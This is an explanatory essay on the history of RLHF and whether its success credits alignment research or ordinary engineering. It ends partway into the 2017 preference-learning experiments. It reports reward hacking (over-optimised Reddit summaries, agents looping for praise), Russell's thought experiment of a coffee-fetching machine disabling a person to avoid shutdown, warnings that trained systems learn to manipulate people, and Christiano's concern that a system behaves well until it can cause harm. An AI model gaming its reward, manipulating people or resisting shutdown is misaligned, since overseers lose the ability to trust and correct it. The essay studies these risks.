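# Does the success of RLHF credit ordinary engineering or dedicated alignment research?

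## What RLHF is and what the dispute over credit is about

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' outputs. People compare outputs and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict those choices, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. The method became famous with ChatGPT in late 2022, and the leading developers of language models have used it extensively since. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one component of "post-training", which covers all the steps by which developers turn a raw language model into something people can use.

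The people who brought RLHF to language models were mostly alignment researchers. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, and many of these researchers studied it because they expected advanced AI to be dangerous otherwise. Sceptics of their field had held that AI companies would deal with such problems in the normal course of building products, and RLHF has since become a normal part of that work. Some people see this as a success for alignment research, while others see it as confirmation that alignment was ordinary engineering all along. Which side has the better case depends a good deal on what RLHF does to a model and what "credit" means.

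### What a base model does

RLHF starts with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. The developer trains it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text with the finished model, a user supplies an opening, and software repeatedly draws a next token from the model's probabilities and adds it to the text.

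This procedure treats a question like any other text. In Lambert's example, a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because questions on the web often come in lists. Lambert also prompted the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It correctly supplied George W. Bush but, because it had not been trained to stop after an answer, continued with the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and a stray search box.

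OpenAI's GPT-3, the model used in the early work, behaved in much the same way. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked it in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, and it produced three more story assignments. When they asked about the purpose of a list in a short computer program, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. They chose these prompts to illustrate the behavior, and they report that GPT-3 answered the programming question about half the time. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that if someone asks GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might set out theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang.

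The main problem with a base model is that it is unreliable. A user can often get the desired behaviour by opening the prompt with a few worked examples, and Ouyang and colleagues found that a well-made opening improved GPT-3's results considerably. But they call the objective of predicting the next token of a web page "misaligned" because it differs from the objective of following instructions helpfully and safely.

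### From base model to assistant

The version of RLHF that became standard is the one Ouyang and colleagues used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labellers, who wrote good responses to prompts. The training set held about 13,000 prompts, some from labellers and some from OpenAI's customers. The model then learned to predict these responses token by token, as it had learned to predict web text.

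Supervised fine-tuning already yields an assistant of sorts and is the main alternative to RLHF, so its weaknesses matter to the later argument. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) name several in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Imitation does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It also pushes the model to copy all the examples, including bad ones. And someone has to be able to write a good answer, which for some tasks is much harder than recognising one.

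The next stage therefore uses human judgments. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeller ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. Each ranking yielded between six and thirty-six pairwise comparisons. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

These comparisons train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. The link between rewards and choices is a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model:

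P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of responses A and B. If they are 2 and 1, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a person would choose A 73% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so rewards of 12 and 11 also give 73%. A reward is meaningful only in comparison with other rewards, and it reflects predicted preference, not truth or benefit to the user.

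Training makes the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. For each pair, the penalty, or loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen response. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Choosing B also leads to a larger adjustment, which narrows the gap between the two rewards by more than choosing A would have widened it. Over many thousands of pairs, the rewards settle at the values that best fit the labellers' choices, even though the labellers do not always agree. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models of this kind on the choices of some labellers and held back those of others. The models predicted the first group's choices 72% of the time and the second group's 70% of the time, which is not far below the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other.

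In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model receives a fresh prompt (InstructGPT's training used about 31,000) and writes a response. The reward model scores the response in place of a human labeller, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Using the reward model makes the method affordable, since nobody could pay people to read every response during training.

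It is also where the method is most fragile. The reward model has learned from a limited sample of responses, and its scores for responses unlike any in that sample may be worthless. If such a response happens to score well, reinforcement learning will find it and produce more of the same. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the form that Stiennon and colleagues use, the quantity the model learns to maximise is

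R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log[ πRL(y|x) / πSFT(y|x) ]

where x is the prompt, y the response and r the reward model's score. πRL(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, πSFT(y|x) is the probability that the supervised model gave it at the start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has not changed the probability of a response, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is zero and there is no penalty. The more training has inflated the probability, the more the response costs.

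As an invented example of the effect, suppose the reward model scores a plain, sensible answer at 2 and happens to score an odd one at 3. The starting model would give the plain answer fairly often and the odd one almost never. Partway through training, the new model gives each 20% of the time.

| | Plain answer | Odd answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the reward model | 2 | 3 |
| Probability under the starting model | 10% | 0.001% |
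| Probability under the model in training | 20% | 20% |
| Logarithm of the ratio | 0.69 | 9.90 |
| Score after penalty, β = 0.2 | 1.86 | 1.02 |
| Score after penalty, β = 0.05 | 1.97 | 2.50 |

With β at 0.2, the odd answer loses its lead and further training will make it rarer, but with β at 0.05 it keeps its lead and will become more common. If training ran to perfection, each answer's final probability would be its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 100%. The plain answer starts out 10,000 times more likely than the odd one. With β at 0.2, the extra point of reward multiplies the odd answer's relative chances by about 148, so the plain answer is still some 67 times more likely. With β at 0.05 the multiplier is about 485 million, which makes the odd answer about 48,500 times more likely than the plain one. Choosing a lower β therefore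 means trusting the reward model more.

Stiennon and colleagues saw this happen with real text. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, varied the strength of the penalty, and had labellers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As the models drifted further from their starting point, the summaries got worse while the predicted preference stayed high, and in the end the reward model's scores ran opposite to the labellers' judgments. The over-trained summary of one post, by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, opens "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and goes on to question marks, swearing and a plea for help. Other posts got summaries in almost the same words. Scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure is called reward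 hacking, and the penalty limits it without removing its cause. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty is also meant to keep the model from collapsing into a single way of answering.

Two other facts about InstructGPT matter for classifying the work. First, RLHF took little computation. Training the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations a second), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. Second, RLHF taught the model little that was new. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the process as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to reach by prompting. Lambert thinks this description fits light post-training better than the much heavier kind that frontier models now undergo.

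### The sceptics' claim, weak and strong

The claim that ordinary development will solve alignment without dedicated effort has a stronger and a weaker version, and people on both sides shift between them.

The weak form of the claim is that developers will fix misbehaviour because it spoils their products. An assistant that answers a request for a story with a list of story assignments, for example, would be hard to sell. This contradicts a common worry among alignment researchers that making a system safer always makes it less capable, a cost they call an "alignment tax", so that careful developers lose out to careless ones. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) replies that a constraint can limit some abilities without affecting others, and that the constraint is often what makes the system worth paying for. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues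 that if companies want aligned systems because they are more useful, alignment may not be as neglected as its researchers suppose.

The weak claim is plausible for misbehaviour that somebody notices, that costs the developer money, and that the developer can still fix after noticing it. Those conditions often hold for a chatbot, but not always. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a customer who builds a product on a language model may want to maximise the time people spend on the platform, which those people may not want. When the two conflict, the developer's incentive to serve the paying customer makes things worse for the user.

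The strong form of the claim is that no dedicated field is needed, even for systems more able than their overseers. Decker comes close to this view in *AI Alignment is the Default*. Arguing against a proposal to pause AI development and use AI to study alignment in the meantime, Decker writes that "alignment research is simply capabilities research, patching particular bugs in the system", and that nobody will find anything deep without contact with the systems in question.

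*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* gives the usual reply that patching works when there is time to do it. If an AI is much smarter than its overseers, and the methods that worked on earlier systems do not fully carry over, the developers may lose control before they can fix the bug. The essay adds a case that is also a problem for the weak claim, in which a developer might know how to align a system and still skip the work for fear that a competitor will finish first.

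The RLHF pipeline makes this disagreement more concrete. The reward model learns only from people picking the better of several responses. A labeller with a Reddit post and two summaries can check the summaries against the post. A labeller with two long technical arguments, neither of which they can follow, will tend to pick the one that looks more convincing, and the reward model then learns to score convincingness. The formula can't reveal this, because a prediction of 73% is only about which response people will choose, whatever their reasons. Stiennon and colleagues said in 2020 that they were particularly interested in tasks where people cannot easily evaluate the output, and suggested training AI systems to help with the evaluation. Such methods are called scalable oversight, and several proposals for it use RLHF as a component.

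The commercial success of RLHF therefore supports the weak claim much more directly than the strong one. It shows that companies will adopt a technique that makes their models behave well, at least when the technique is cheap and customers can see the difference. It supports the strong claim only if the problem stays the same kind of problem as systems become more capable than the people who judge them, and that is what the two sides dispute.

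Many alignment researchers accept Decker's separate point about contact with real systems. Ouyang and colleagues describe their approach as improving current systems instead of thinking abstractly about systems that do not yet exist, and they call the resulting feedback essential. They concluded that alignment research should be done this way, which does not mean that nobody needs to do it on purpose. The disagreement also does not divide neatly into people inside the field and people outside it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he thinks current strategies will be enough, while the article itself argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

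### Three questions about credit

People who ask whether alignment research deserves credit for RLHF may be asking where RLHF came from, what difference it made, or whether it is enough to align AI systems.

Origin concerns whose idea RLHF was and who did the work. The first page of the InstructGPT paper calls it a joint project of OpenAI's alignment team, and OpenAI presented it as the first application of its alignment research to a product. But parts of the technique are older. Stiennon and colleagues trace their approach to reward modelling back to research on ranking, which others had applied to search results, and they took the drift penalty from earlier work on dialogue systems. Contractors also did much of the labour, spending thousands of hours comparing summaries for the Stiennon project alone. The claim that alignment researchers "invented RLHF" could mean that they invented the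 ingredients, combined them, or showed that the combination works on language models.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person, group or piece of work. For a technique like RLHF, that difference is more likely to be a length of time than a yes or no. If product teams with no interest in advanced AI would have arrived at RLHF two years later, alignment researchers are responsible for those two years and any lasting difference in the technique's form, but not for its existence. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay in which one of the method's developers defends having worked on it, a critic argued that the work must have been neutral on balance if others would have done it anyway. The reply was that "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters", as it does in most of science and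 engineering. That leaves open whether sooner was better, since the head start helped safety research but also made AI products more attractive.

The counterfactual also depends on how RLHF is defined. According to another comment in the same thread, some people use the term only for reinforcement learning against a reward model, while others extend it to any reinforcement learning technique in which human reviewers supply the reward, including fine-tuning a model on its own outputs that reviewers rated highest. The broader the definition, the easier it is to believe that someone else would soon have come up with it.

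Sufficiency is about whether RLHF solved the problem the field was set up to solve. A technique can come entirely from alignment researchers, and arrive years earlier because of them, without solving that problem. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their approach does not directly face the problems that arise only with superhuman systems, and OpenAI called the InstructGPT models "far from fully aligned or fully safe" in its announcement.

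Someone can consistently think that alignment researchers developed RLHF for language models, that others would have done so within a few years, and that it doesn't address the hardest part of alignment. Much of the confusion comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. For example, some people conclude that alignment needs dedicated teams because an alignment team built RLHF, but they don't show that others wouldn't have built it anyway. The fact that every company now uses RLHF is likewise taken as evidence that alignment is ordinary engineering, though widespread use doesn't prove that RLHF is sufficient or show who would have developed it without alignment researchers.

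### Motive and method

A further difficulty is that the same work can be dedicated alignment research in its motive and ordinary engineering in its method. Dedicated research here means work people undertake mainly because they expect advanced AI to be dangerous unless someone studies alignment in its own right. "Engineering" often means a method of building something, measuring how well it works, and fixing what goes wrong. Ordinary engineering in the full sense also has a motive, which is to make a system useful or saleable.

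Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries is a clear case. They say they were motivated partly by longer-term concerns about AI systems diverging from what people want, and that mistakes will become subtler and more dangerous as systems grow more powerful. In the study itself, they trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and counted how often people preferred the results. Without the passages on motivation, the paper would read as solid applied language research.

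Ouyang and colleagues make the same distinction. In a footnote, they grant that companies that deploy machine learning commonly fine-tune models on human data. They see a difference in purpose, because those companies want a model that performs well on their own particular task and are not trying to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. A sceptic who classifies the work by its methods can reasonably call it engineering, and an alignment researcher who classifies it by its purpose can just as reasonably call it alignment research.

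Sometimes a technical choice has both commercial and alignment reasons behind it. RLHF made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests, and the team recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original text-prediction training. Any product team would want to do that, because customers dislike a model that has got worse at translation. Ouyang and colleagues gave another reason: if alignment makes models perform worse, developers of future, highly capable systems will have an incentive to leave them unaligned. Either reason would have led to the same fix, so the fix can't show which one mattered more. Finding out whether the alignment motive made a difference requires looking at who took up the problem, when, and what people with only commercial reasons were doing at the time.

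## Before RLHF reached language models: earlier methods and rival predictions

People outside alignment research had been training machines on human judgments for years before anyone applied RLHF to a large language model. Most of them worked on robots, games or translation, and they used human feedback because it was cheaper or easier to get than the alternatives. Together they developed most of the parts of RLHF. During those years, several prominent AI researchers predicted that engineers would make AI safe as a normal part of their work. Alignment researchers disagreed with that prediction, and they were divided over whether human feedback could make AI safe.

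### Scoring an agent's actions

The reward model goes back at least to *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), which aimed to let people without technical training teach an agent, a program that chooses actions in a game or controls a robot. Programming an agent takes skill, and demonstrating a task requires a teacher who can do it. Judging whether the agent has just done well or badly requires neither, and Knox and Stone argued that people could judge performance even on tasks too hard for them to do themselves. Stiennon and colleagues made a similar point about summaries in 2020.

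Before TAMER, some researchers had trained robot dogs with the clicker method used on real dogs, and an agent called Cobot had learned from rewards given by users in an online chat room. TAMER differed in learning to predict the reward its trainer would give. It then chose the action with the highest predicted reward, and could continue after the trainer had left.

Knox and Stone tried it on Tetris. They described the board with 22 numbers, such as the height of each column and the number of holes, and TAMER predicted the trainer's reward for placing a piece from the changes the piece would make to those numbers:

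predicted reward = w1 × Δf1 + w2 × Δf2 + … + w22 × Δf22

Each Δf is the change in one of the numbers, and each w is a weight that TAMER learns. After each piece of feedback, TAMER changes every weight by α × (actual reward − predicted reward) × Δf, where α is a small constant. Suppose the weight on holes is −0.5 and a placement adds one hole and changes nothing else. The predicted reward is then −0.5. If the trainer gives −1, the error is −0.5, and with α at 0.1 the weight falls to −0.55, so the agent will avoid holes a little more.

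Nine people, four of them with no background in computer science, trained TAMER agents. By the third game, the agents were clearing about 66 lines on average. Among the programs Knox and Stone listed that learned without a human trainer, the quickest took 120 games to reach its peak of 50 lines per game. But most of the TAMER trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further. The best of the other programs eventually reached more than 586,000 lines, after 3,000 games. For a later version, *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the Atari game Bowling, and every agent matched or beat its trainer's average score.

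Scores are difficult to use partly because trainers' standards rise as the agent improves. Knox and Stone knew this, so they had TAMER give more weight to recent feedback. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal without walking through certain squares, and rated each step from −50 to 50. In the last round, every participant saw the dog take the same first step. Those who had watched it behave badly in earlier rounds gave that step 9.8 on average, while those who had watched it take a passable route gave it −18.3.

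Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore treats feedback as a comment on whether the agent is doing better or worse than usual. In the notation of reinforcement learning this is the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s, and V is what it can expect if it follows its current habits. If three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3, the middle one has an advantage (Q − V) of about +1 for an agent that nearly always picks the worst, so a trainer should praise it. Once the agent has learned to pick the best, the same action has an advantage of about −1, and the trainer should criticize it.

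COACH trains the agent directly on the trainer's signal, without a reward model. One of its co-authors used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball or hiding from it, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned only the simpler ones and tended to forget what it had learned. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learning from raw pixels in Minecraft. A COACH agent learns only while someone is watching, a limitation that a reward model avoids. Modern RLHF handles trainers' shifting standards differently, by having people compare responses to the same prompt side by side.

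MacGlashan and colleagues also described what alignment researchers call reward hacking. When earlier experimenters treated human feedback as an ordinary reward for the agent to maximise, agents often fell into unintended cycles of behaviour that kept earning praise. Robotics researchers noticed the problem and designed around it because it kept their robots from working properly. The sceptics expected engineers to deal with such problems, and they were right about small systems supervised by a trainer.

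### Comparing whole attempts

Another group of researchers, mainly in France and Germany, asked people for comparisons instead of scores. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was motivated by swarms of robots, where the designer knows what the whole swarm should do but cannot write down a reward for each robot or show it how to behave. The designer can still look at two attempts and say which is better. So the robot makes an attempt, the expert compares it with the best so far, and the program revises its estimate of what the expert likes and chooses another attempt.

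APRIL sums up an attempt as the share of time the robot spent in each of a number of states, which it finds by grouping similar sensor and motor readings. It gives the attempt a utility

J(u) = w1 × u1 + w2 × u2 + …

where each u is a share of time and each w is a learned weight. As a simplified example, suppose one attempt spends 60% of the time stuck against a wall and 40% moving, and another spends 20% stuck and 80% moving. If the expert prefers the second, its utility should be higher. The difference between the two is 0.4 × (wmoving − wstuck), so the weight on moving has to be larger than the weight on being stuck. Many sets of weights will usually fit the expert's answers. To choose the next attempt, APRIL estimates how good the better of the new attempt and the current best would be, averaged over those possibilities. This saves the expert's time, since an attempt that is sure to disappoint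 teaches little.

In simulations, APRIL needed about 15 comparisons to catch up with a rival method that had started from an expert's demonstration. However, no expert took part, and a program made the comparisons instead. In one test, on drug doses for a simulated cancer patient, the program chose whichever treatment left the smallest total of tumour size and toxicity after twelve months. Fürnkranz, Park and colleagues trained agents to rank the actions available in each situation, and they also calculated preferences from the numerical results of simulated attempts.

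The methods nevertheless moved steadily closer to RLHF. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, estimated a reward function from comparisons between pairs of attempts and then trained an agent on it, without a model of how the environment would respond. The last two stages of InstructGPT's training follow the same two steps.

The field's main weakness was that its problems were small. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, reported that researchers had tested nearly all the methods on standard toy problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with preferences calculated from a known score. The best methods typically needed 5 to 40 preferences. Some experiments did involve real people, including one in which a robot arm learned to hand a bottle comfortably to someone sitting,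 walking or running.

Another exception shows that the number of human judgments was not always the limit. Two of the survey's authors had trained a chess program on the symbols that experts add to published games, such as an exclamation mark for a very good move. Their best results used 2.12 million preferences, whereas InstructGPT's rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts could have yielded at most about 1.2 million. But the chess program learned only how to weigh 15 features that its designers had chosen, and it only approached the performance of a hand-made evaluation. Wirth and colleagues noted that few methods in the field could learn anything more complicated than a weighted sum, and those that could scaled poorly to larger problems. They thought that deep neural networks, which alignment researchers had just used in their Atari experiments, overcame this difficulty but needed many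 more preferences.

That judgment matters for credit because it came from researchers who had spent years on the same problem for a different reason, which was to spare experts the trouble of designing rewards. They classified the alignment researchers' work as one more method in a long table, distinguished by its ability to scale, and did not present it as a new idea. Safety research was also starting to influence them. The survey's first example of what goes wrong with hand-written rewards is reward hacking, for which it cites a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and other safety researchers.

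### Ratings of language

Outside the alignment field, machine translation researchers came closest to RLHF for language models. They wanted to train on ratings because ratings cost less than written translations. A bilingual person can rate a translation much faster than they can write one, and websites that translate posts or product listings can collect ratings from their users for free.

Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, called translation "a natural candidate problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback", but they trained their system on simulated ratings instead of collecting ratings from people. They started with BLEU, an automatic score for how closely a translation matches a reference translation. To make the scores resemble human ratings, they rounded them to a few levels,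 as star ratings do, skewed them, and added random error. They based the error on existing human evaluations, in which one person could easily give anything from 20 to 80 to a translation with an average score of 50 out of 100. The system still improved when the simulated ratings were this noisy. They presented the simulation as a way to find out whether human feedback would work before paying for a full study with real people.

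Real users' ratings worked less well than simulated ones. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues used feedback from the shopping site eBay, where users had rated the translated titles of some 70,000 products about 148,000 times on a five-star scale. These ratings were too unreliable to improve the translations significantly, but indirect evidence from users' behavior when searching for products across languages did help.

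Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, then tried collecting fewer ratings more carefully. They had 16 university students rate 800 translations on a five-point scale and another 14 compare the same translations in pairs. They trained a model on these judgments to estimate how people would rate a new translation, then used its estimates as the reward to further train a translation system that had already learned from ordinary examples. Every stage of InstructGPT's training has a counterpart here. They also limited how far the system could explore, so that it would not produce translations unlike any the reward model had learned from, which is the same purpose the drift penalty serves in RLHF.

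The improvement was small but real, from a BLEU score of 27.0 to 28.1. Learning directly from the 800 ratings without a reward estimator gave 27.5, so the estimator helped. When Kreutzer and colleagues instead gave the system unlimited, perfect automatic feedback, it reached 32.5, which suggests that the amount and quality of feedback had limited the earlier results. They also found that scores worked better than pairwise comparisons, which gave 27.8. RLHF for language models later settled on comparisons, so this group might have built a somewhat different technique if it had scaled up its work first.

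Two projects in 2019 contributed further components of RLHF for language models. Florian Böhm and colleagues trained a reward model on human ratings of about 2,500 summaries of news articles, then trained a summariser against it. People preferred its summaries to those of a system rewarded for overlap with reference summaries. Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained dialogue systems on recorded conversations, with rewards based on signs that the user was enjoying the exchange, such as positive language or laughter. They wrote these reward functions by hand instead of learning them from people's choices. They also penalised the system for drifting from the original language model, and Stiennon and colleagues adopted that penalty.

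By 2019, researchers with no stated concern about advanced AI had trained reward models on human judgments, optimised language systems against them and found ways to limit the damage when the reward was wrong. Each system only translated, summarised or chatted, and none was a general-purpose model that could follow any kind of instruction. Unless the human data was a by-product of something else, it usually amounted to a few thousand judgments at most. The work also depended partly on alignment research. Kreutzer and colleagues followed the 2017 paper on the Atari experiments in using pairwise comparisons, although the underlying Bradley–Terry formula dates from 1952. It is therefore difficult to say what the translation researchers would have done after 2017 without alignment research.

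### Predictions that safety would take care of itself

Some of the best-known sceptical statements from these years mainly concerned timing. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI arising in the next few hundred years. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the main American AI association when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who answered, two thirds thought it was more than 25 years away and a quarter thought it would never come.

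In 2018, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that AI was like any other technology, which people develop gradually, test before using and keep adjusting to make it safer. If he was right, there was little need for a separate field to prepare for failures in advance.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, defended a similar view at length in September 2019. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had written an essay for *Scientific American* arguing that intelligence does not come with a drive to dominate. When LeCun shared it on Facebook, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, answered with a thought experiment about a machine whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the machine off, and it has a button that would disable that person. The plan that earns the most reward includes pressing the button,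 even though nobody built in a drive to survive or dominate.

LeCun replied that this could happen only if people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine were "ridiculously stupid" about its objective, and that "existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such." He expected sensible designers to add safeguards, as carmakers add brakes, and to correct the objective when something unexpected went wrong. He argued that humanity had shaped people's objectives through education and law for thousands of years, and that machines would be easier because engineers could change their objectives directly. If all else failed, he wrote, people could build a second machine to disable the first.

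During the exchange, LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, after seeing the side effects. Neither man disputed what had happened, but Russell thought it proved his point, since a company full of capable engineers had given the wrong objective to a system that billions of people used. LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of finding a problem and fixing it. RLHF would later divide people in much the same way, with some focusing on the fix and others on why it had been needed.

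Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, tried to find out where LeCun and Zador differed from Russell. He thought the question was whether people could close the gap between a machine's objective and human values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not accept even the remaining 0.1% risk to humanity. Bengio was hopeful about teaching machines values instead of giving them fixed rules. But he pointed out that mistakes had done limited, local damage when the agents making them were weak, and would do more as machines and organisations gained power.

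Each side also said something that applies directly to RLHF. LeCun argued that autonomous systems would need "a trainable part in their objective", so that the people in charge could teach them to behave through simple interaction instead of programming. This fairly describes a reward model. Russell advised against using reinforcement learning with a fixed objective in systems that deal with people, because such a system "will learn how to manipulate the human". A reward model is a fixed objective while a training run uses it, so Russell was in effect warning against a central part of RLHF.

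### What alignment researchers expected

Paul Christiano began posting about training AI on human evaluations in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He later said that in 2015 he already thought the simplest plausible approach to alignment was to have people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, rate an AI's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train the AI to take highly rated actions. This approach resembles TAMER, which also relied on its trainer to consider long-term consequences. Other alignment researchers were trying to specify human values formally or to define what it would mean for an AI to have little impact on the world.

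Christiano did not expect the simple version to be enough. He thought that people would often be unable to predict an action's consequences, and that a system might behave well until it had the chance to do serious harm, then act too quickly for anyone to stop it. He was unsure whether these problems would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society. He wanted to develop the basic method partly so that researchers could study its failures and build better methods on it, such as using AI systems to help people evaluate difficult work.

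Christiano says few people were interested in those failures because people did not expect the method to get that far. He recalls that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, considered it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. He also says much of the earlier alignment research was necessary only if the method needed far too much human data.

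This is one person's memory, published after ChatGPT had made his side of the argument look good, but the technical literature partly supports it. Akrour and colleagues replaced their expert with a program, and Nguyen and colleagues simulated ratings to avoid the cost of a study. Christiano himself considered simulated feedback for his first project at OpenAI until Amodei, his manager, persuaded him to use real people. But Knox and Stone had by then been working with human trainers for nearly a decade. The doubt was less reasonable for simple tasks, but it was reasonable for complicated ones, because nobody had yet shown that a practical amount of human feedback would be enough for them.

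The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, had a deeper objection. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed building machines that learned to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then using what they had learned as the reward for more intelligent machines. This was an outline of a reward model, seven years before TAMER. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied in 2008 that a network trained to recognise smiles might respond just as strongly to a tiny picture of a smiling face, and that a powerful enough machine might then fill the galaxy with such pictures. The objection was that training examples do not distinguish what people want from everything else that looks the same to the learned model, and that a powerful optimiser will find things that satisfy the model but are not what people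 want.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether the more elaborate versions could work. Christiano says Yudkowsky often dismissed plans as too complicated to work in practice, including some that were not much more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human raters. Christiano thought Yudkowsky made these judgments because he had too little experience getting complicated things to work.

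### Which predictions RLHF could test

Christiano was clearly right that RLHF would be practical. With InstructGPT, a few dozen labellers were enough to change how a very large language model responded to almost any request. People in both alignment and ordinary machine learning who had thought human evaluation too expensive were wrong. This supports crediting dedicated alignment research, since Christiano pursued the method when he thought most of his colleagues had dismissed it. The support would be stronger if nobody else had been pursuing it.

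LeCun's trainable objective and Pinker's gradual adjustment also fit RLHF well. But both men expected engineers to make such corrections in the normal course of their work, and InstructGPT's engineers belonged to an alignment team. RLHF therefore confirms their prediction about the method, but not about who would need to develop it. Researchers can test Russell's warning about manipulation on the same systems, because chatbots interact with people constantly and are rewarded in training for pleasing them.

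The statements by Brooks, Ng and Etzioni's respondents concern how soon dangerous AI might arrive. The success of a training method is very weak evidence about that. The rapid progress of AI since those statements were made bears on them much more directly.

Russell's argument about the coffee machine and Yudkowsky's about smiling faces concern systems that can plan around human interference or remake the world to suit their objective. LeCun said in 2019 that nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine that could invent new strategies in the real world. InstructGPT, which answered prompts with text, was not such a machine, so its good behaviour could not refute these arguments. The garbled summaries that Stiennon and colleagues got from too much optimisation show the mechanism Yudkowsky had in mind, but any labeller could spot them, and LeCun had always said that people would correct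 failures they could see.

The most important disagreement is the hardest to settle with evidence from RLHF, because both sides expected training to work at first and would have predicted a well-behaved chatbot in 2022. LeCun thought people would be able to train AI systems to behave and would go on correcting them as they became more powerful. Christiano thought that training on human judgments would work for a while but might fail once systems did things that people could not evaluate.

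## 2017 to 2020: the first experiments by alignment teams

Soon after Paul Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017, he began testing whether people could train a modern AI system by making a practical number of judgments. He worked with Dario Amodei and Tom Brown at OpenAI and with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind. Over the next three years the OpenAI group moved from simulated robots and video games to text, and by September 2020 it had nearly every step of the procedure that later turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

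### Comparing short clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, started from tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Earlier researchers had found that people can often judge such work more easily than they can demonstrate it or write a reward formula for it.

Their system runs three processes at once. An agent acts in a simulated world, and reinforcement learning trains it to earn more of the reward that a reward model predicts. The software shows a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and the person picks the better clip, calls it a tie or says that the two can't be compared. The reward model trains on all the answers so far, and the agent adapts to the updated rewards.

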